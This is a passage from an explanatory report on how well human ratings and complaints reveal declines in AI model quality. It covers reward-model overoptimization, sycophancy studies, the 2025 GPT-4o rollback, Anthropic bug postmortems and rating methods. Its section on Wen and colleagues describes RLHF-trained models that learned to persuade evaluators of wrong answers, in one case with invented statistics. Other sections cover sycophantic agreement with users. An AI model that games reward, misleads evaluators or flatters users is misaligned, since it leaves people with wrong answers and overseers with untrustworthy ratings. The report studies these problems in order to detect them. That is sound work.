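Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, measured this kind of decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its preferences and used the smaller models' scores to select answers or train a language model. They then scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

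The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller reward models' scores kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the change in the gold score followed the formula

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The values of α and β depend on the reward model. The improvement peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem.

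The gold model stood in for the raters, so its falling score means fresh ratings would have detected this decline. Only the smaller models' predictions of those ratings were wrong. Something similar may have happened at Meta, where one version of the chat model did well in the reward model's comparisons but didn't increase engagement among real users. A developer can guard against this by regularly asking people to rate new outputs.

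Later work suggests the problem is common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it occurs across training methods and model sizes. According to *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), it persists even when developers run several rounds of RLHF. The same paper cites evidence that reward models give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted answers, which also seem to attract votes from people.

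Collecting more preferences helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated that the possible gain in quality is roughly

$$\text{gain} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread in quality between answers, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K is the limit on how far training may move the model, measured by the same divergence. If every answer were relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the maximum gain by only about 40%. The formula also implies that developers should allow a larger K only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows, because moving further risks overoptimization. Its general shape fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, but the judge was again a large reward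 model.

Neither experiment could show what happens when people themselves prefer bad answers. In that case, training could raise both the predicted ratings and the real ones while the answers got worse.

### When people approve more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this possibility with human raters. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs. Both tasks could be scored without relying on the raters' judgments. Several people working without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions, and each program had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

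The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. One came from a general reward model based on votes from Arena, and the other came from a task-specific model based on people's judgments of arguments about reading questions. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

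For each task, evaluators judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions, without knowing which were which. The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programming task had ten evaluators, all students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. All evaluators earned more for correct judgments. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

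| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. A company that relied on these evaluators would have concluded that training had made the models better. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed.

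The extra approvals appear to have gone mostly to wrong outputs. If correctness didn't change, approving another wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving another right one raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. For programs, the two rates rose by almost the same amount, so practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the general reading reward, wrong answers accounted for about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approvals of right answers fell by 4.8.

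Training made the mistakes harder to find. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one option and then the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The program written for the same problem before training passed 58% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

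### How strong is the evidence?

The rise in approval of wrong answers is too large to be due to chance. The increases were 18 to 24 points, and the margin of error is about 13 points, since they seem to be based on about 100 questions per task that both versions got wrong. The overall changes in approval are less certain, since with 250 questions the margin is about 9 points if the two sets of judgments are independent. Most evaluators, including nine of the ten programmers, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few careless people don't explain the result. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, and used the full three minutes on both versions' answers to the reading questions.

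The time limits may explain more. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, so few people could have read a whole one in three minutes. The rest had to rely on the model's argument or search for supporting text. Someone with half an hour would probably have noticed more of the errors, but many users spend less than three minutes on an answer before rating it.

The programming result was also likely from the start, because the reward favoured programs that passed the kind of check evaluators were going to use. Wen and colleagues defend the reward by showing that it matched evaluators' judgments (a correlation of 0.59) about as well as evaluators matched each other (0.63). The full set of tests correlated with evaluators' judgments at only 0.49. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a reward closely matches the judgments of raters who check too little, but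 not how often ordinary training produces such a reward.

It is also unclear whether the model was given the passage when it was trained on the reading task. The paper lists the question and answer options as the model's input, but not the passage. However, some of the model's arguments quote the passage, so the list may be incomplete. Without the passage, it would have been much easier for the model to become more persuasive than more accurate.

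Both models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and they were often wrong before training. A more capable model might get more answers right, leaving fewer errors to hide, but it might also argue more convincingly for its wrong answers. The study doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### Training on correctness instead

To check whether any further training would have made the models more persuasive, Wen and colleagues trained them again, rewarding only correct reading answers and programs that passed every test. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions.

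This time correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than further training in general, had made wrong outputs more convincing.

The control also shows that ratings can fail to reflect an improvement. The reading model had learned to pick the right option more often, but its training didn't reward it for explaining its choice well. Its explanations weren't convincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure, which counted as not approving. A company that used approval to choose between these models would have picked the ones that had learned to persuade people over the ones that had become more accurate.

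### Do people rate sycophantic answers higher?

Sycophancy is a simpler way for a model to earn high ratings, because the model only has to agree with the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence, from three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict that an online community had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

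Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, including in the imagined conflicts, where those replies contradicted the community's verdict. In the live conversations, the difference was 0.46 points on a 7-point scale. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were also more willing to use it again, more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

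However, Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral condition. They say people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore don't show that ratings would keep rising if a fairly agreeable chatbot became even more agreeable.

The study by Naveed and Fain, described earlier, suggests that ratings might not keep rising as an assistant becomes more sycophantic. Its ordinary assistant was already sycophantic, agreeing with the user's stated view 72% of the time on one set of opinion questions, where 50% would be neutral. The accuracy-focused assistant agreed 55% of the time and the most sycophantic one 90%. In discussions of political questions, people rated their satisfaction with the ordinary assistant at 4.41 out of 5 and with the accuracy-focused one at 3.76, but making the ordinary assistant more sycophantic didn't significantly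 raise its ratings.

A company that made its assistant less sycophantic might therefore see ratings drop and mistake the improvement for a decline. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or the way the assistant did it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warmer, more human style had no significant effect on the replies' ratings, which suggests that agreement matters more.

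The wording of the question may matter too. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose the other chatbots to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to value its objectivity. People might therefore have picked a different chatbot if asked which one gave the best advice.

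### What preference data reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the human preferences that companies use for training favour sycophantic answers. The study examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. The researchers used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but the effect was small. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

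Sharma and colleagues then tested 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the mistake and explained why, and a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with it. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers didn't necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves, and people who did might have chosen the sycophantic answer more often. On the other hand, the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up, and the sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because a reward model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

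The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred sycophantic answers over corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Yet using this reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers made some forms of sycophancy less common, while reinforcement learning made some more common.

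A larger analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker preference for agreement. It used an automatic grader to measure how strongly answers validated the user's claims in three datasets of human preferences. In many pairs, the two answers were equally validating. When they differed, people preferred the more validating answer about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and on Arena, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

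Much of this preference was reasonable, because it was often strongest when the user was right. But it varied widely between datasets. When Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred answer was the more validating one 23 percentage points more often than it was the less validating one. In Community Alignment, the preferred answer was slightly more often the less validating one. A company could therefore get a more or less sycophantic model depending on whose ratings it trains on.

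Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. After learning from examples of good answers, but before training on preferences, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. For example, it raised one model's score from 85% to 92% on a test of agreement with users' opinions, but lowered another model's score from 53% to 48% on a test of giving in to pushback.

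These results count against the idea that training on preferences always makes a model sycophantic. They don't rule out a large increase in sycophancy when a developer gives users' approval more weight, as OpenAI did in 2025.

### How ChatGPT became too agreeable

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest case of this kind in a live service. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It didn't report testing each change's effect on sycophancy separately, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings-based reward contributed.

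Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But none of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' concerns, and it released the update.

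The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test of the same kind probably wouldn't have prevented this, because users seemed to like the new version. More ratings would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The A/B test also wasn't an independent check on the training, since its measures included thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve.

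OpenAI learned within days of the full release what its smaller test had missed. It attributes this to early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback", but doesn't say whether the share of thumbs up fell. Feedback could also mean written complaints, which may describe a fault that a rating can't. With many more users, there would also have been more extreme cases to notice and report. The episode therefore shows that users can help to quickly reveal a decline that makes outputs more pleasing, but it doesn't show that their ratings reveal it.

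In its May 2 account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. It also planned to improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version first. Most importantly, it committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgments even when A/B tests look good. That rule could have stopped the April update, but only if OpenAI had recognised that a model testers found "slightly off" had a serious fault.

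## Do users notice when a live service gets worse?

Users notice faults in live services, but a fault that spoils only a small share of responses may barely change the average rating. The best evidence comes from two periods when people complained about Claude and Anthropic later found the causes. Nobody would have wanted these faults, whereas users seemed to like the flattery in the GPT-4o update at first.

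### Three bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run Claude. The first mistakenly sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

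The second bug, from August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. An English answer might include a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third bug affected how Claude chose its next word. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, then picks at random from the more likely ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely words, and a fault in the compiler (the software that translates code for the chips) sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround had hidden the fault until engineers removed the workaround in late August. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

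Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. By late August, the complaints were more frequent and persistent, and the company began to investigate. Negative reports jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

The company's tests didn't detect the problems users were reporting. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, Claude might write faulty code, then fix it after getting an error message. A test that checks only the final program would record a success, even though the user had seen the error.

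### Three changes in 2026

The second series of faults affected Claude Code, the programming assistant. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the first was a deliberate trade-off. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, although medium effort had done slightly worse in internal tests. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 the company reversed the change.

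The second was the bug that made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning again on every later turn of the session, so Claude had less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff all missed the bug. It appeared only after a long break, and an unrelated change hid it in most staff sessions.

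The third was an instruction, added on April 16, to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between actions. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, and two models scored 3% lower on one of them with the instruction. They removed the instruction on April 20.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Days |
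|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Unlikely words | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Compiler fault | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4 (one model), September 12 (another) | 9–18 |
| Lower reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Discarded reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Length limit | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

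The fix for the first bug took two more weeks to reach every platform. These periods don't show how quickly users noticed, because a company also needs time to believe the complaints, find the cause and decide what to do. For example, Anthropic knew about the lower reasoning effort from the start and spent part of the 34 days trying to make the setting clearer. But in 2026, as in 2025, the company struggled to distinguish the early reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first.

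### How a small fault disappears in an average

Neither account includes average ratings, so they don't show whether the share of thumbs up or the average session score fell. A simple calculation shows how small the fall might have been:

$$\text{fall in approval} = \text{share of responses affected} \times \text{fall on those responses}$$

Suppose users normally approve of 90% of responses, and a fault lowers approval of the responses it affects by 10 points. If it affects 16% of responses, overall approval falls by 1.6 points. If it affects 0.8%, overall approval falls by 0.08 points. The table also includes a worse fault, which lowers approval of affected responses by 50 points. The last column uses the earlier formula for approval rates to give the number of ratings needed from each period, before and during the fault.

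| Share affected | Approval of affected responses | Overall approval | Ratings needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 80% | 88.4% | 5,900 |
| 0.8% | 80% | 89.92% | 2,200,000 |
| 16% | 40% | 82.0% | 290 |
| 0.8% | 40% | 89.6% | 90,000 |

If users rate 0.6% of responses, as Google's developers did, collecting 2.2 million ratings takes about 370 million responses. The 16% figure applied only to the worst hour, so the fault would have been even harder to detect in a daily average.

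Engineers can avoid most of this dilution if they know which groups of responses to compare. If they compared ratings between the two types of server, they could detect the milder fault when it affected 0.8% of responses with about 16,000 ratings in total, only about 126 of them for affected responses. But in August 2025 nobody knew that the type of server mattered, and a company that compares many groups will find some differences by chance.

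A fault can show up more clearly in complaints than in ratings, because people rarely complain about a good answer. Suppose an affected response is ten times as likely as a normal one to cause a complaint. Total complaints would then rise by about 7% if the fault affected 0.8% of responses, and by 144% if it affected 16%. The factor of ten is an assumption, but the result fits what happened at Anthropic, where the first reports looked like normal variation and the later ones didn't.

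The bug also affected some users more than others. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and some had many. A user who gets many bad answers can be right that Claude has got worse, even if the average for all users has hardly changed.

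### Complaints that engineers can check

Anthropic gives users much of the credit for finding the faults. In *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, it thanked them for "detailed community reports" that had helped identify and isolate the bugs. In 2026, it thanked people who had used its feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples" online.

In one of the 2025 fixes, engineers first saw the compiler fault in a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5. They later noticed that users' complaints about Claude Opus 3 matched the same fault, and reversed the change there too. A lower average rating for Opus 3 could have shown that something was wrong, but not that it was the same problem.

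A detailed complaint can also rule out a cause. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, read five conversations that a user reported. All of them used high effort, so the lower default effort setting couldn't have caused the errors. Claude did no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a software version number. Its answers on turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to think on each turn. He said this was still under investigation, and Anthropic's later list of three faults doesn't include it.

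Some users did much of the analysis themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) describes how Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching the problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms closely match the faults Anthropic found, though the company's account doesn't confirm every claim in her report.

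Ratings can help engineers find problems even if the average rating doesn't change. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't reported as feedback. The company therefore asks people to press thumbs down when something goes wrong. A few hundred thumbs down might not affect the approval rate, but they can direct engineers to conversations worth reading.

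Complaints prompted the 2026 investigation, but it took a broader automatic test to find the damage from the length limit. Anthropic also had a reason to be generous to its users, since some had cancelled subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by its earlier responses (Fortune, 2026). Neither account gives the number of detailed complaints that didn't lead to a fault, so we can't tell how reliable such complaints are.

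Users also have to be watching the output to notice a decline. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious when someone works with Claude directly, but it may go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later. As more people leave AI agents to work alone, users may see fewer of the faults they would once have reported.

### Complaints with no known cause

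Users sometimes complain of a decline when the company can't find one. In August 2024, many people agreed with a Reddit post claiming that Claude had been "dumbed down". The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* (2024) reports that Anthropic said it had found no widespread issues and had not changed the model or the system that runs it. The company also asked for anything "specific or replicable".

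There are good reasons to expect users to report declines that haven't happened. The Decoder suggests that users get used to what a model can do and start to expect too much. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison similarly said that people who complained of a decline in GPT-4 were probably seeing more of its flaws "now that the novelty has worn off".

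Bad luck can also look like a decline. Suppose a steady 10% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and each user asks 20 questions a day. A typical user gets two bad answers, but about 4.3% of users get five or more. With a million users, that's about 43,000 people who have a noticeably bad day even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Some of them will complain online and find others who had the same experience.

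However, Anthropic's failure to find a cause in 2024 is only weak evidence that there was none. In 2025 and 2026, its tests at first failed to detect real faults. Its 2024 statement covered the model and the system that runs it, but the Reddit user had blamed Claude's web interface. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and related products, not in the underlying model.

A comparison group could help separate real faults from spreading suspicion. In 2025, the server bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests made through Google Cloud. If complaints from those customers had risen as much as everyone else's, the rise would probably have come from publicity rather than the bug. Anthropic's account doesn't make this comparison.

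### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known dispute over whether a live AI service had gotten worse began when Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's models. In the first version of their paper, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users had been complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the result seemed to prove them right.

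All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always called these prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. The article concludes that both versions were guessing, and that their usual guess had changed from prime to composite.

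Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. This seems to contradict the critics, probably because they had removed composites with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About 95% of composites in the range have such a factor, and the March version could apparently recognise many of these easy composites but not the hard ones.

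GPT-4 therefore did get worse at this task, though by less than the first figures suggested. Most of the decline came from a change in how it responded to instructions. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but the June version usually just gave an answer, and the average response shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the prompt left out that request, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. The critics argue that this is a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability, but they accept that either may affect users in much the same way.

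However, GPT-4 did better in June on questions that required combining several facts, and the older GPT-3.5's score rose from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same prime-number test. Whether the service had got worse therefore depended on which model people used and what they asked it. Chen and colleagues didn't test the tasks that people had complained about or collect satisfaction ratings, so their results don't show whether the complaints were right.

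Automatic tests of changes like these also have limits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of deployed models, including the one by Chen and colleagues, and notes that none reports the smallest change it could detect. Chen and colleagues did check how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again. The rates were 2.8% and 7.0%, far too low to explain the fall on the prime-number test.

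### When users misjudge how much AI helps

A user who thinks a model has got worse is usually comparing it with their memory of how it used to perform. A trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, suggests that such comparisons can be badly wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI.

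The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The programmers' comparison was difficult because they did each task only once, either with or without AI, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Someone who thinks last month's Claude would have solved today's problem faces the same difficulty. But the programmers were estimating time rather than rating output quality, and AI may have made the work feel easier even when it took longer. The trial was also small, and although it shows that people can miss a harm, it doesn't measure how often they do.

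In a later experiment, METR (2026) tried to measure the effect of newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because people who liked AI most didn't want to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR thinks AI probably does speed programmers up more now, so the 19% slowdown shouldn't be applied to current tools.

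Satisfaction ratings can look normal after a decline in quality if the people who notice it cancel, or if dissatisfied users stop rating, because the ratings then come from those who remain.

People continue to report large benefits from AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast and multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could see the public work of two of them and is confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

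### When comments and scores disagree

The same person can give a high score and describe a serious problem. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, analysed about 10,000 surveys from fans who had just been to a baseball game. Fans rated their overall experience from 0 to 10 and were then asked to explain the rating. Without seeing the scores, GPT-4.1 tried to predict each one from the fan's comment.

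With the best prompt, 69% of GPT-4.1's predictions were within one point of the fan's score. Of the others, 86% were too low, so about 27% of all fans gave a score at least two points higher than the model predicted from their comment. One fan wrote about an exciting win and then a "VERY unpleasant experience" with a vendor. The model predicted a 4, but the fan had given an 8.

Some of these errors had to be underestimates, because a prediction can't be two points above a score of 9 or 10. But even among fans who gave scores from 2 to 8, where large errors were possible in both directions, about 91% of the large errors were underestimates.

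Hong and colleagues think fans score the whole day but comment on whatever stood out, which is often a long queue or expensive parking. Part of the gap may instead come from the model, since language models tend to give low scores to text that contains complaints. Changing the prompt, partly by telling GPT-4.1 not to penalise isolated complaints too heavily, reduced the average gap from 0.96 to 0.83 points. The 27% figure therefore probably overstates how often fans' comments and scores disagreed.

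A programmer might similarly report that Claude forgot an instruction, but give the session a high score because the program worked in the end. Only the comment would reveal the fault. A score can also reveal dissatisfaction that is harder to see in the comment. One fan's comment began with praise for the game and then complained about a broken promise of free tickets. GPT-4.1 predicted a 9, but the fan had given a 1.

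These disagreements matter less for averages. The companion paper, *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), found that the scores predicted from comments closely followed the daily trend in fans' own scores, with a correlation of 0.92. When a whole day went badly, both measures fell. But a fault that affects only a few people barely changes the daily average of either measure, even when their comments describe it clearly.

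## Which ways of collecting judgments detect more?

A team can often detect a smaller decline by changing how people judge outputs, without collecting more ratings. It can show raters a good version to compare with, or pay experts to mark errors. Both methods cost more per judgment than a thumbs up, but they can reveal faults that thumbs-up ratings don't.

### Comparing an output with the original

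Audio and video engineers have long needed to detect losses in quality that most people would never mention. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes standard tests for this. Its *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), also called BS.1116, covers damage "so small as to be undetectable" unless researchers control the test rigorously and analyse the results statistically.

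In a BS.1116 test, an expert listener hears three recordings. The first is always the original. The other two are the original again and the compressed version, in random order. The listener has to identify the hidden original and grade the damage to the other. This exposes guessing, because someone who can't hear a difference will be right half the time, and will get 12 or more out of 16 right only about 4% of the time. The organisers also look for recordings that are hard to compress, since listeners may not hear any difference in easier ones.

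ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), or BT.500, contains two similar methods for video, called double-stimulus methods because viewers see both the original and the processed version. Fora Soft, a software company, explains that in the first, viewers know which version is the original and rate the damage to the processed one, from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". In the second, they rate both versions without knowing which is which, and the result is the difference between the two ratings.

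Taking the difference between paired ratings removes variation unrelated to the damage. Suppose single ratings have a variance of 1, of which 0.5 comes from differences between prompts, 0.2 from rater severity and 0.3 from noise. If different people rate different outputs from each version, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of ratings per version. If the same people rate both versions' answers to the same prompts, only the noise remains and the variance is 0.6/n. The paired design needs only 30% as many ratings for the same precision.

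A chatbot's answer has no undamaged original, but a team can compare it with an answer from an older version of the model or one that an expert has checked. The choice of reference matters because raters may penalise a correct answer for differing from it. ITU also warns that using BS.1116 for large, obvious damage wastes time and may be less reliable than using a simpler test. For intermediate quality, ITU (2015) describes a method called MUSHRA, in which listeners rate several versions together with a hidden original and deliberately poor versions called anchors.

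### Asking experts to mark errors

Translation researchers have compared expert error marking with ordinary ratings. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, took translations from the 2020 edition of the WMT translation competition. They chose ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, including two or three sets by people. Professional translators highlighted up to five errors in each passage and labelled their type and severity. The researchers then calculated

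$$\text{penalty} = 5 \times \text{major errors} + \text{minor errors} + 0.1 \times \text{minor punctuation errors}$$

A completely garbled passage got a penalty of 25. Crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals also scored the passages from 0 to 6, and WMT had already collected scores from 0 to 100.

The table shows how many pairs of systems each method ranked in the same order as error marking did. Random rankings would agree on about half.

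| Method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's original scores | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowdworkers, 0–6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0–6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

In WMT's scores, a human translation came last in each language pair, but both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The one ranked last in German was a deliberately free paraphrase. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

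These results suggest that who judged the translations mattered more than whether they marked errors, since professionals produced almost the same ranking with a simple score as by marking errors. But each passage had three ratings from professionals and at most one from crowdworkers, so some of the difference between the two groups may be noise. The crowdworkers also ranked the German translations quite well, but their average scores were very close together, from 4.85 to 5.31, compared with 3.32 to 5.16 for the professionals, so a smaller study could easily have put the translations in the wrong order.

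Freitag and colleagues argue that error marking is necessary when two systems are close. They cite two Chinese-to-English systems that were 0.04 points apart on the professionals' scores and 0.29 apart on error-marking penalties. But the two scales aren't comparable. As a share of the gap between the best and worst machine systems, the differences are 29% and 35%, so error marking was barely better at separating this pair.

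The clearer advantage of error marking is that it shows what has gone wrong. If mistranslations double while grammar errors stay level, a team knows where to look. But error marking takes a lot of work. Freitag and colleagues estimate that getting close to the full study's ranking takes 951 ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese. They recommend rating short extracts from many documents and using the same passages for every system.

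### Giving reviewers more time

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) re-examined English-to-Russian translations from WMT24. They collected two new sets of judgments on eight systems, counting the human translations as one. In-house reviewers used WMT's method, marking errors as minor or major and then giving a score from 0 to 100. Thirteen professional translators used a new method with five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

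| Judgments by | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Distinct groups of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24's annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| In-house reviewers | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
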